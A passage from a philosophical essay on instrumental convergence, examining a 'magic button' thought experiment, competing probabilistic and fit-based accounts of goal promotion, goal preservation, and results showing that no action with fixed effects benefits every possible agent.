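The drawback of this solution is that it changes what Epimenides wants. If he cares only whether his welfare is below zero, not how far below, it is hard to see why a welfare of −2.5 should leave his desire mostly unsatisfied.

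The button is meant to achieve a goal completely, so it fails if pressing it leaves Nora's goal only partly met. Perhaps she would prefer one press to a hundred, so that her goal is still partly met after the first, but no presses would have been better.

### What the button can still claim

We could repair the claim by restricting it to agents with at least one unachieved goal that their own press could immediately achieve without contradiction. Every such agent has a reason to press the button. This restriction leaves out Nora, the recluse, the person looking for the largest prime and the climber who only wants to walk to the summit. It still covers an enormous variety of goals, including many that no ordinary action could serve. It also fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows exceptions.

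The alternative is to allow any possible goal and replace "every agent" with "almost every agent". Nora would then count as an exception, just as she would in the million-dollar case if she wanted nobody ever to take the money. This is closer to how Sharadin defines convergent reasons, but it requires a way to say how common exceptions are.

Giving each agent its own button would not avoid the choice. A second button might help Nora by ensuring that nobody ever pressed the first. But another agent's only goal could be that nobody ever presses any magic button, and no button could help that agent.

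### Achieving a goal by replacing it

It might seem easier to help these agents by changing their goals. Suppose that pressing the button makes Nora stop caring about buttons and start wanting two and two to make four. One of her goals is now achieved, and the button has had to do very little.

In an example of this kind from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the injections bring no pleasure. If satisfying more strong desires makes your life better, the drug improves it every day. Parfit thinks hardly anyone would welcome the offer. He suggests that a desire theory should count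 only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or about large parts of it, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

Heathwood, who defends the simpler theory, argues that artificially aroused desires are either not defective or defective only in ways the theory can accommodate. But even if satisfying the new desire is good for you once you have it, that doesn't give you an instrumental reason to acquire it. According to promotionalism, a reason to take the drug has to come from a goal you have when you decide. You might have such a goal, for example to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Otherwise the drug creates a desire and then satisfies it without bringing you closer to any of your existing goals.

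Pressing a button that replaces an agent's goals can still serve a goal the agent already has, but only if the agent already cares about having its later goals satisfied. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) describes a choice between moving to Oxford and moving to Sweden to become a professional folk fiddler, where you will come to prefer whichever life you choose. Someone who wants to end up preferring the life they have would achieve that goal either way.

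Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not keep a goal just because keeping it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. Philosophers who write about convergent means often include goal preservation for that reason, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives "desire preservation" as one of the standard examples. Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

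A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, but she paints that day, while she still has the goal. When she stops on the second day, she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. According to the argument, she is never irrational about means.

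Dropping a goal could be permissible under instrumental rationality. Suppose someone intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, but does not intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that on one common view, this person can become coherent again by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Critics object that the three don't seem equally rational, since giving up a belief just because it is inconvenient looks worse than the other two.

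Some critics of the timing argument replied that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to a goal she has. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack a necessary means, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time anything fails. The critics answer that means-irrationality is the failure to take the means, which happens on the first day, rather than the later failure to achieve the goal.

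The critics seem right about Marian if she simply wants the wall to be blue, because that goal doesn't depend on her still caring about it on the second day. The timing argument is more convincing for goals that do include such a condition, such as wanting cake on one's birthday provided one still wants it then. Someone who stops wanting cake before their birthday doesn't frustrate that earlier goal by going without it.

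We can put the same difference in terms of utility functions over histories. Let V₀ be the agent's current way of scoring states, Vₜ the way it will score them at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could choose the action that leads to the highest value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + ...

or the one that leads to the highest value of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + ...

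An agent that uses the first sum judges the whole future by what it wants now, and will normally try to stop its goals from changing. An agent that uses the second judges each moment by what it will want at that moment. It would welcome a button that made it want whatever was going to happen anyway, unless another action would raise the sum more.

Even if the timing argument succeeds, it doesn't give every agent a reason to press a button that replaces its goals. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational, but this doesn't rule out its having some reason to keep the goal. Promotionalists will normally say it has such a reason if keeping the goal makes achieving it more likely. Nora, who judges the future by what she wants now, still has no reason to press. Pressing would bring about the one thing she wants to prevent, even though she would have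 no complaint afterwards.

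## What it means for an action to promote a goal

For most agents, unlike Nora, pressing the magic button makes one of their goals certain. Whether this gives them a reason to press it depends on how we define "promotes". Most philosophers say an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline, which we then have to specify. If an agent was going to get what it wanted anyway, pressing the button may not make that any more likely.

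The general form of this definition, which Sharadin calls probabilism about promotion, is

doing A promotes goal G if and only if P(G given A) > B.

Here P(G given A) is the probability that G comes about if the agent does A, and B is the baseline that this probability has to exceed. Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* describes a raffle that shows why B matters. Rhys wants to win a bicycle, and there are 500 tickets. If he buys 50 of them, his chance of winning is 50/500 = 0.1. His chance would be 0 if he bought none and 0.2 if he bought 100. Buying 50 seems to promote his goal, so B should be below 0.1, but we need a rule that explains why.

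### Choosing a baseline

Mark Schroeder sets the baseline at the probability of the goal if the agent does nothing. This works well for simple cases like opening an umbrella to stay dry. People standing in the rain are more likely to stay dry if they open an umbrella than if they do nothing, so opening it promotes their goal. If they are under a canopy, opening it doesn't promote their goal, because they would stay dry anyway.

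But sometimes doing nothing is the best way to achieve a goal. Sharadin imagines that Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, where someone has rigged the result. Artie will get the job by doing nothing more, and will lose it by doing anything else, even politely following up. Artie plainly has a reason to do nothing. Yet on Schroeder's definition, doing nothing doesn't promote Artie's goal, because it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing would.

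Evers had already raised this problem by asking what "doing nothing" is. If it means sitting absolutely still, nobody can ever have a reason to sit absolutely still, and the same problem arises if it means carrying on with what one was already doing, such as staring out of the window. It could also mean doing anything other than A, but then there is no single baseline. If A is giving Katie 100 pounds, giving her 99 or 101 would count as doing nothing, and either might serve the giver's goal just as well.

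Elson could accept some vagueness about what doing nothing is, but objects that if an action has to do better than the baseline to promote a goal, nobody can have a reason merely to stay at the baseline. Elson calls this the problem of the "sticky baseline". If you will receive £1,000 for doing nothing for ten minutes, you surely have a reason to do nothing.

Stephen Finlay proposed comparing A with not doing A:

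P(G given A) > P(G given not A).

This allows Artie to have a reason to do nothing, since doing something would lose the job. But Finlay's definition fails when an agent has more than one good option. In another of Sharadin's cases, Artie can email the department chair, the dean or the college president. An email to the chair or the dean will secure the job, but an email to the president will lose it. If Artie doesn't write to the chair, Artie will write to the dean, so the job is certain either way. On Finlay's definition, writing to the chair therefore doesn't promote Artie's goal, even though it guarantees the job.

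Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, gave the original case of this kind, and much of the later debate is about it. Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B would each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C would guarantee that she doesn't. She pushes A, but would otherwise have pushed B. Finlay's definition implies that she has no reason to push A. Behrends and DiPaolo point out that she seems to have more reason to push A than to push C, which is hard to understand if she has no reason to push A. One could reply that Debbie's action is really "pushing A or B", which does make a difference. They answer that we can give her some extra reason to prefer A, so that she intends to push that button in particular.

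Nor does the problem depend on having two equally good options, as Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, shows with a choice of restaurants. Someone who wants Thai food has a 60% chance of going to Thai Patio, a 30% chance of going to Spicy Thai BBQ and a 10% chance of going to Zankou Chicken. The probability of getting Thai food is 0.9 at Thai Patio, 0.2 at Spicy Thai BBQ and 0 at Zankou Chicken. If this person doesn't go to Spicy Thai BBQ, the probability of Thai food is

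(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77.

Since 0.2 is less than 0.77, going to Spicy Thai BBQ doesn't promote the goal on Finlay's definition. But someone who wants Thai food clearly has a reason to go there rather than to Zankou Chicken.

Perhaps the most natural baseline is the probability of the goal just before the agent acts. Eden Lin defends a view of this kind. On this view, as Sharadin and Dellsén state it in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, an action promotes a goal if and only if it makes the goal more likely than it was before. Sharadin objects that the earlier probability already reflects what the agent is likely to do. Artie, who now has the job, wants tenure and is choosing between three plans.

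| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Artie chooses, the probability of tenure is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

If Artie decides to publish sporadically, the probability of tenure falls to 0.75. So on this view, publishing sporadically works against Artie's goal, even though it gives Artie a far better chance of tenure than never publishing. The probability beforehand is so high only because Artie is conscientious. If we swap the first and last figures in the middle column, so that Artie will probably never publish, the probability beforehand is only about 0.095. Publishing sporadically then promotes the goal, even though the chance of tenure from each option has not changed.

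Elson gives an extreme version of this by removing button B from Debbie's case, which leaves one button that works and one that doesn't. If the probability that she will push A is q, then the probability that she will get what she wants is also q, and pushing A raises it to 1. The increase is 1 − q, so it shrinks as she becomes more likely to push A. At q = 1 there is no increase, and so she has no reason to push A. An agent that is certain to do the right thing would therefore have no reason to do it, so a reason couldn't explain why the agent is certain to do it. Lin doubts that such cases exist. Elson replies that they are no more artificial than the other cases in this debate.

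Elson also considers softening the result by saying that Debbie has a reason against pushing C, since pushing it would make her goal less likely. She would then still have most reason to push A, but no reason for pushing A, which Elson finds too implausible to accept.

Another way to defend this baseline is to leave some facts out of it. Coates, in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, responds to Debbie's case by counting only the goal's "intrinsic" likelihood before the action. By this measure, a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on 3 even if God would make it land on 3 every time. Debbie's readiness to push B is also extrinsic, so pushing A can still raise the probability. Sharadin doubts that we can separate intrinsic facts from extrinsic ones so neatly. The strength of a desire seems intrinsic to it, but philosophers usually define that strength by what the agent would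 do in various circumstances, and Coates has to leave out facts about what Debbie would do.

### Comparing one action with another

Suppose it is a friend's birthday. Snedegar says that this is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon cake. If we ask only whether it is a reason to bake a chocolate cake, we have left something out. Snedegar concludes that a reason never simply supports an action, but supports it against one or more alternatives. Sharadin and Dellsén apply the same idea to promotion:

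doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if P(G given A) > P(G given B).

We no longer need a general baseline, because the other action serves as one. In the rigged competition, doing nothing rather than following up promotes Artie's goal of getting the job. Writing to the chair rather than the president also promotes it, but writing to the chair rather than the dean does not. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes the goal of tenure, since 0.75 is greater than 0.001, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. Going to Spicy Thai BBQ rather than Zankou Chicken promotes the goal of eating Thai food. These results all seem right, and they don't depend on how likely the agent is to choose any of the options.

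People often say that an action promotes a goal without saying what they are comparing it with. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand for a comparison with an alternative that is clear from the conversation, usually not doing the action. They think this helps explain why Finlay chose not doing the action as the baseline. Schroeder may have chosen doing nothing because that is sometimes the obvious alternative.

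If reasons come from promotion, they must be comparative too, and Sharadin uses this consequence against Bostrom's argument about acquiring resources. It also raises a worry. Someone who wants to get in shape has a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and a reason to walk rather than drive. They should also have a reason to jog rather than drive, but if every comparison creates its own reasons, it is unclear what guarantees this. Snedegar answers that promotion guarantees it, because if jogging promotes the goal better than walking, and walking better than driving, then jogging promotes it better than driving.

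Snedegar extends the account to choices between more than two actions. Given a set of alternatives, a goal gives an agent a reason for an action if it promotes the goal better than all the others, and a reason against it if any other promotes the goal better. Suppose someone has to travel fifteen miles to campus in under an hour, and can jog, cycle or drive. Driving is most likely to get them there on time, so they have a reason to drive and a reason against cycling, even though cycling is more likely to get them there on time than jogging.

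### Moving the world closer to a goal

Sharadin defines promoting a goal in terms of how well the world fits the goal, rather than how likely the goal is. This is meant to explain why someone who wants to have no desires at all seems to have a reason to undergo Buddhist training that would leave her with fewer. If the probability of her having no desires is stuck at zero, the training can't make her goal more likely, so it wouldn't count as promoting the goal under a definition based on probability.

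The definition starts by putting possible worlds in order. We write w ≽ v if world w fits the goal at least as well as world v. We write w ≻ v if it fits strictly better, that is, if w ≽ v but not v ≽ w. Then

doing A promotes G if and only if w(A) ≻ w(now),

where w(A) is the world that results from doing A and w(now) is the world as it was before. Worlds can differ greatly and still fit a goal equally well. For someone who wants six bars of chocolate, a world where they have six bars and a Democrat wins the White House is no better than one where they have six bars and a Republican wins.

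An action can promote a goal without making the world fit it better, as Sharadin recognises. If someone wants to go to the State Fair, can only get there by driving, and has no petrol in the car, filling the tank promotes the goal. But the person is still not at the fair, so the world fits the goal no better than before. In the 2014 paper, Sharadin therefore counted either an increase in fit or an increase in probability as promotion.

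This creates a new problem when fit and probability move in opposite directions. Sharadin and Dellsén imagine Annie, who wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. Someone offers her a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 bars in exchange for all 49 of hers. She has no other way to get 100, so the trade makes her goal more likely and promotes it on the 2014 definition. This seems absurd, since she will almost certainly end up with nothing. In a second version, she has no chocolate but holds 49 of the 100 tickets in the lottery, and someone offers her a single bar for all of them. This trade also counts as promotion, because one bar fits her goal better than none.

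Their solution combines the two measures. Let F(o) be a number from 0 to 1 for how well an outcome o fits the goal, where 0 is complete frustration and 1 is complete satisfaction. The expected fit of an action A is then

EF(A) = the sum, over every outcome o, of P(o given A) × F(o).

This is the formula for expected utility with fit in place of utility. Doing A rather than B promotes the goal if and only if EF(A) > EF(B), and the difference can measure how much it does so.

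Suppose each bar adds 0.01 to the fit. If Annie keeps her 49 bars, the expected fit is 0.49. If she trades them for the ticket, it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. In the second version, keeping her tickets gives 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49, and accepting the single bar gives 0.01. She promotes her goal by refusing both trades. The answer could change if she cared very little about getting fewer than 100 bars. If a goal is all or nothing, so that F is always 0 or 1, the expected fit of an action is the probability that it will achieve the goal, so comparing expected fit is the same as comparing probabilities.

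Whether we need fit depends on whether people have reasons to pursue goals they can't achieve. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, suspect that the apparent reason comes from a neighbouring desire. Agatha, who wants to have no desires, probably also wants to have fewer, and the training would promote that. To test this, they remove the neighbouring desire by supposing that Agatha wants to have no desires but, if she must have some, would like to have many. It is then far from obvious that she has any reason to undergo the training.

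Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, replies with a slightly different case in which Agatha wants none of her desires ever to be satisfied, a version of the goal of achieving nothing. Even if her reason to act comes from a neighbouring desire that fewer of them be satisfied, her reason to want fewer seems to be that she wants none. If all reasons come from promotion, having the neighbouring desire must then promote the original one. It can't do so by making the original desire more likely to be satisfied, because satisfying that desire is impossible. The argument assumes that she has a reason for the neighbouring desire, and Sharadin admits that the link between the two desires could instead be merely psychological.

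Lin also considers the case without the neighbours. If the impossible desire is the only thing that favours taking a pill that frustrates some of one's other desires, Lin thinks that any unpleasantness, however mild, would be enough to outweigh it, which suggests that there was no reason to take the pill. Sharadin and Dellsén don't share this intuition. They compare two pills, one of which frustrates all the desires the other does and one more, and think there is a stronger reason to take the one that frustrates more.

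Part of the answer may depend on how Agatha ranks the ways of falling short. If she would rather have many desires than few, and so prefers 511 to 499, it is hard to see why 499 should count as a better fit just because it is closer to zero. Sharadin and Dellsén favour letting fit vary from agent to agent, depending on how much each cares about complete success. Ranking outcomes by Agatha's own preferences would go a little further in the same direction.

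### Goals that will come about anyway

Behrends and DiPaolo also describe a case in which Julie has a single button in front of her. She knows that pressing it will get her what she wants. She doesn't know that if she leaves it alone, a man called Black will make sure she gets what she wants anyway. They think her pressing the button promotes her goal. If she presses it, Black does nothing, and everything happens as it would have if he had never existed, so it is hard to see how his standing by could make a difference.

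Sharadin's 2014 paper turns cases like these into a general test. Suppose that an action A would guarantee a goal, and that if the agent doesn't do A, it will do something else that also guarantees it. The probability of the goal is then

P(A) × 1 + (1 − P(A)) × 1 = 1

before the agent has done anything, so nothing can raise it. But Sharadin takes it to be common sense that the agent has a reason to do A, and concludes that any account of promotion has to allow for this.

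Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, draws the opposite conclusion. Fischer argues that if reasons come from desires, an agent has a reason to act because the action affects whether a desire will be satisfied. On this view, how the desire comes to be satisfied is irrelevant, so a desire that is certain to be satisfied gives the agent no reason to act.

The disagreement depends partly on a principle Lin identified, that an action promotes an outcome if it causes that outcome. Lin argues that we needn't accept this principle, and Chappell (2015), in *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion*, argues that we should reject it. Any reason must have some weight, so it must be able to outweigh some possible opposing reason, however weak. But if pressing the button had any downside for Julie, even a slightly sore finger, she would do better to leave it to Black. Her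 supposed reason to press could never outweigh anything, so Chappell concludes that it is not a reason.

A reader of Chappell's post objected that the same test would eliminate too many reasons. If two buttons would each give an agent what she wants, she seems to have a reason to press each of them, even though the slightest drawback to pressing one would make the other better. Chappell answered that the agent instead has a reason to press at least one of the buttons. The corresponding reason for Julie would be to either press or not press, which she can't fail to do.

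This answer seems right, and it separates Julie's case from Debbie's. It matters that Debbie pushes A or B because she could still push C and get nothing, whereas Julie will get what she wants whatever she does. Julie is like the doctor whose patient was certain to get pain relief without the second drug. Perhaps she seems to have a reason to press because we consider the case from her point of view, and she has never heard of Black and thinks the outcome depends on her.

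Sharadin and Dellsén account for both reactions by allowing two readings of the probabilities. Objective chances determine what actually promotes a goal, while an agent's own degrees of belief determine what promotes it from that agent's point of view. Julie's press promotes her goal only in the latter sense. But in *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), Behrends and DiPaolo rejected the three interpretations of the probabilities they examined and concluded that nobody had yet offered a satisfactory probabilistic account.

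### A baseline that is easy to beat

Elson wants a single definition that doesn't require us to name an alternative each time, and so sets the baseline as low as reasonably possible. An action promotes a goal if the agent could have done something else that would have made the goal less likely. Debbie's pushing A qualifies because she could have pushed C. So does Artie's publishing sporadically, because Artie could have published nothing, and so does Rhys's buying a single raffle ticket. Julie's pressing doesn't qualify, because Black has left her no way to do worse.

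The baseline is still sticky, but an agent stays at it only by doing as badly as it could have, and we seldom want to say that someone has a reason to do that. Elson writes that the definition "makes promotion easy and reasons cheap".

Snedegar rejects such a definition because of cases like the trip to campus. Cycling is more likely than jogging to get the traveller there on time, so they would have a reason to cycle because they want to arrive on time. Driving is more likely still, so by Snedegar's account of reasons against, they would also have a reason not to cycle because of the same wish. Snedegar finds it implausible that one consideration could be both a reason for and a reason against the same action because of a single goal. Someone who accepts Elson's definition could avoid this by rejecting Snedegar's account of reasons against and saying only that there is more reason to drive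 than to cycle.

Elson's account may make reasons too easy to come by, which is a more serious worry for anyone looking for reasons that all agents share. On this account, brushing your teeth promotes the goal of finishing your novel, since you could have burned the manuscript instead. An agent can nearly always do something disastrous for any goal it has, so nearly everything else it does will promote that goal. This is close to what McPherson called explosion. Elson can still say that an agent has much more reason to write a chapter than to brush its teeth, since a reason is stronger when the action promotes the goal more. But if reasons are this easy to come by, an action that every agent has some reason to do would be no surprise, and the interesting question would be how strong those reasons are.

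### What the accounts imply about the button

Ben wants to play the cello, and pressing the magic button would make him able to play at once. The accounts agree that pressing it promotes his goal if he will never learn otherwise. They disagree if a benefactor will give him the same ability at the same moment whether or not he presses. They also disagree if he would otherwise take a pill that works just as surely, although he could do neither and never learn.

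| Does pressing promote Ben's goal, compared with: | He would otherwise never learn | He will learn whatever he does | He would otherwise take an equally sure pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| doing nothing (Schroeder) | Yes | No | Yes |
| not pressing (Finlay) | Yes | No | No |
| the probability just before (Lin) | Yes, unless he was certain to press | No | No |
| a stated alternative (Sharadin and Dellsén) | Yes | No | Yes, rather than doing neither; no, rather than taking the pill |
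| how well the world fitted the goal before (Sharadin, 2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the worst he could do (Elson) | Yes | No | Yes |

Lin's view has an odd result even in the simplest case. If Ben is certain to press, he is already certain to learn. Pressing therefore does not raise the probability that he learns, so on Lin's view he has no reason to press. The same goes for any agent so reliable that it is always certain to press.

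If Ben will learn to play whatever he does, only the account that compares how well the world fits his goal before and after he presses gives him a reason to press. The fit improves because he can't play yet and will be able to afterward. But if Chappell is right about Julie, Ben has no reason to press, which counts against this account. Sharadin and Dellsén's later version also implies that he has no reason, because the expected fit is the same either way.

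It helps that the button works immediately. Suppose the benefactor isn't coming until next year. Pressing the button then doesn't make Ben any more likely to be able to play eventually, but if he also wants to play this year, it makes that certain. We could also design the button to always achieve a goal that would otherwise be in doubt. In Ben's case, it could send him to Peru instead. The only exceptions would then be agents whose goals are all certain to be achieved without a press, whom no button could help.

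The pill is different because Ben can fail to take it. On Finlay's account, he has no reason to press the button if he would otherwise take the pill. It seems strange that having a pill in the cupboard could remove his reason to press. If he would also press the button whenever he didn't take the pill, the account implies that he has no reason to do either. Elson's and Schroeder's accounts avoid these results, as does the contrastive account if we compare pressing with doing neither.

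Now suppose that instead of the pill, Ben has a second magic button identical to the first, so pressing either would make him able to play the cello. Pressing the left button rather than the right one doesn't promote his goal, because the probability that he achieves it is 1 either way. Pressing the left one rather than walking away does promote it, provided he wouldn't learn by walking away. Schroeder and Elson would say that he has equally strong reasons to press each button, so they don't favour one over the other.

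Snedegar's account seems to handle this case less well. When the options are {press left, press right, press neither}, neither button does better than every alternative, so Ben has no reason to press the left one and no reason to press the right one. Snedegar concedes that such results are a bit counterintuitive. But Snedegar also allows us to divide an agent's options more or less finely, and when the options are {press a button, press neither}, Ben does have a reason to press a button. This is much the same as Chappell's answer about the two buttons. Sharadin's claim about the magic button should therefore be that every agent whose goal is still in doubt has a reason to press it rather than leave it alone. That doesn't imply a reason to press it rather than do something else that works just as well.

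## When an action helps an agent overall

An agent can have a reason to press the magic button even if pressing harms its other goals. To find out whether pressing would help the agent overall, we can compare expected utilities, which take all its goals into account.

### When achieving one goal harms another

Ruth wants the piano out of her living room, and she also wants her son to become a pianist. Her son's career matters ten times as much to her, so we can give the piano goal a weight of 1 and the career goal a weight of 10, and let her utility be the total weight of the goals she achieves. As things stand, nobody is ever going to move the piano, and her son has a 0.5 chance of becoming a pianist. Her expected utility is

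1 × 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.

Pressing the button makes the piano vanish. Her son can then practise only at school, and his chance falls to 0.3. Her expected utility is now

1 × 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4.

Pressing the button promotes her goal of getting rid of the piano, so she has an instrumental reason to press it, but she does better overall by not pressing it. She values an empty living room at 1, and she loses 1 for every 0.1 drop in her son's chances. Pressing would therefore help her overall only if his chances stayed above 0.4.

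Adding up weights like this assumes that the value of achieving one goal doesn't depend on whether the agent achieves the other. Kenny, who needed both a loaf and a cake for his display, would gain nothing from just one, so for him we would have to give each combination its own utility.

The answer also depends on which goal the button achieves, and Sharadin leaves this open. If it made Ruth's son a pianist and left the piano where it was, her expected utility would be 10. If it were equally likely to achieve either of her two goals, pressing would be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, which is still better than 5. She should press if the chance that it makes her son a pianist is more than one in six.

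The button is supposed to have only one effect, but making the piano vanish also harms her son's prospects, because it leaves him with nowhere to practise at home. The button would have to do something extra to make up for that. So to rule out this harm, "only one effect" would have to mean "no effect on how likely the agent's other goals are". On this reading, pressing gives Ruth 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, and it helps anyone whose goals we can weigh separately in this way.

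No button can meet this condition if two goals contradict each other. Suppose Otto wants to live alone, with a weight of 1, and to live with his sister, with a weight of 10. He can't do both at once, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If each has a probability of 0.5, his expected utility is 5.5. Pressing a button that guarantees he lives alone reduces the chance that he lives with his sister to zero, so his expected utility falls to 1.

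Pressing repeatedly would help Ruth. After the first press had removed the piano, a second could make her son a pianist, for a total of 11. She might sensibly accept the loss from the first press if she knew she could press again. Otto, however, could press forever without making lasting progress. If his sister lives with him, a press sends her away, and the next press brings her back. Each press achieves a goal that was unachieved at that moment, so according to promotionalism he always has a reason to press again, but he should obviously stop as soon as she is in the house.

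We could redesign the button to achieve whichever goal would raise the presser's expected utility the most, and to do nothing if none would raise it. Pressing it would then never lower the presser's expected utility. But the button's effect would have to depend on everything the presser cares about, and the effects of ordinary actions don't depend on what the agent cares about.

### Fixed effects cannot help everyone

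Suppose that any agent has a 0.9 chance of staying dry if it takes an umbrella and a 0.2 chance if it leaves the umbrella at home. For an agent whose utility is 1 for being dry and 0 for being wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it has 0.2. Multiplying these utilities by −1 gives an agent whose utility is −1 for being dry and 0 for being wet. For this agent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.9 and leaving it has −0.2, so it should leave the umbrella at home.

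We can do the same with any two actions that lead to different probabilities over outcomes, as long as those probabilities are the same for every agent. Let P₁(o) be the probability of outcome o given the first action, and P₂(o) its probability given the second.

1. Since the probabilities differ, some outcome is more likely under one action than under the other.
2. If that outcome is more likely under the first action, let X be the set containing just that outcome. If it is less likely, let X be the set of all the other outcomes. Either way, P₁(X) > P₂(X), because the probabilities under each action add up to 1.
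3. Let u be the utility function that gives 1 to every outcome in X and 0 to the rest. The expected utility of the first action is P₁(X) and that of the second is P₂(X), so an agent with this utility function prefers the first.
4. An agent with the utility function −u gets −P₁(X) from the first action and −P₂(X) from the second, so it prefers the second.

If the probabilities don't differ, every agent is indifferent. So if actions have the same effects whoever takes them, none is better than another for every possible agent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves a version of this result and adds that infinitely many sets of desires favour each action, since any two different numbers would do in place of 1 and 0. The result holds whether the probabilities are based on what an action would cause or on what it is evidence for.

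The orthogonality thesis implies that the second agent is possible. If an intelligent agent could have the utility function u, it is hard to see why another couldn't have −u, though the two kinds of agent needn't be equally common.

Promotion is limited in the same way when each agent has only one goal. Suppose one agent's only goal is that the outcome be in X, and another's is that it not be. The probabilities of these goals sum to 1, so an action that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. It is easier to promote at least one goal of each agent when agents have several, since an action with fixed effects might promote some goal of each while hindering the rest.

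The magic button escapes this limit because the outcome of pressing it depends on what the presser wants.

When there are three or more actions to choose from, there can be one that nobody should choose. Gallow illustrates this with several actions whose outcomes are known and one whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose a café serves tea, coffee, juice and a "surprise", which is one of the three chosen at random. A customer whose utilities for tea, coffee and juice are 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.5 on average from the surprise, so the surprise is better than juice. But no customer can prefer it to all three drinks, because the average of three numbers is never greater than the largest of them.

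The exception is a customer who enjoys being surprised, for whom tea chosen by the waiter is a different outcome from tea ordered by name. Gallow shows that if our description of an outcome includes the action that led to it, then for any action, infinitely many sets of desires make that action better than every alternative. Gallow thinks we should describe real decisions this way, since a real agent may care about what it does as well as the result.

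### Agents who all want more of the same thing

An action with fixed effects can be better for everyone if we restrict what agents may want. Economists usually assume that agents prefer more to less, as *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes. Suppose that everyone wants more money, although they may disagree about how much an extra pound is worth. Two free raffle tickets offer these chances:

| | £0 | £10 | £100 |
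|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Blue ticket | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The red ticket gives a 0.8 chance of at least £10, compared with 0.6 for the blue ticket, and a 0.5 chance of £100, compared with 0.3. Economists say that one lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another when it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level and more likely to reach at least one.

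Everyone who prefers more money should take the red ticket. To see why, we can build up the expected utility of a ticket in steps:

EU = u(£0) + P(at least £10) × [u(£10) − u(£0)] + P(at least £100) × [u(£100) − u(£10)].

Everybody who takes a ticket gets at least u(£0). They also get the first step up if they win at least £10, and the second if they win £100. The red ticket's advantage is therefore

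0.2 × [u(£10) − u(£0)] + 0.2 × [u(£100) − u(£10)].

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money. If the three utilities are 0, 1 and 2, the red ticket is worth 1.3 and the blue ticket 0.9. If they are 0, 9 and 10, the red ticket is worth 7.7 and the blue ticket 5.7. Someone who has no use for more than £10 still gains from the red ticket, because it is more likely to provide at least £10. An agent who wants to be poor would choose the blue ticket, but we have excluded such agents by assumption.

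Dominance is also necessary for agreement among all such agents. If one lottery is less likely than another to reach some level, an agent that cares only about reaching that level will prefer the other. *Betting on Bets* (2026) states that dominance is both necessary and sufficient, and notes that for many pairs of lotteries, neither dominates the other. For example, neither £10 for certain nor a coin toss for £100 or nothing dominates the other. The coin toss pays £50 on average, but someone who needs £10 for the train home should take the certain £10.

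Agents may also want more of several things without agreeing on how to trade one for another. Suppose that everyone wants more money and more free time. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) points out that stochastic dominance extends to outcomes that we can only partly rank. One action dominates another if it is at least as likely to land the agent in every set of outcomes that the agent could never leave by gaining money or time. These sets replace the minimum amounts of money that we would use if agents wanted only money. A pay rise with the same hours would pass this test, but one with longer hours would fail because someone who values free time highly enough would turn it down.

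### Having more options

The umbrella leaves the person who wants to be wet worse off, but a shop that rents out umbrellas doesn't, because nobody has to rent one. Call the set of things an agent can choose its menu, and suppose that a longer menu includes everything on a shorter one. The best option on the shorter menu is still available on the longer one, so the best option on the longer menu must be at least as good:

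the largest u on the longer menu ≥ the largest u on the shorter menu.

The same goes for an agent with utility function −u, who will pick something different. An agent strictly gains when one of the added options is better for it than everything on the shorter menu. This doesn't contradict the result about u and −u, because the outcome of getting a longer menu depends on what the agent then chooses, so the probabilities of the final outcomes are no longer the same for every agent.

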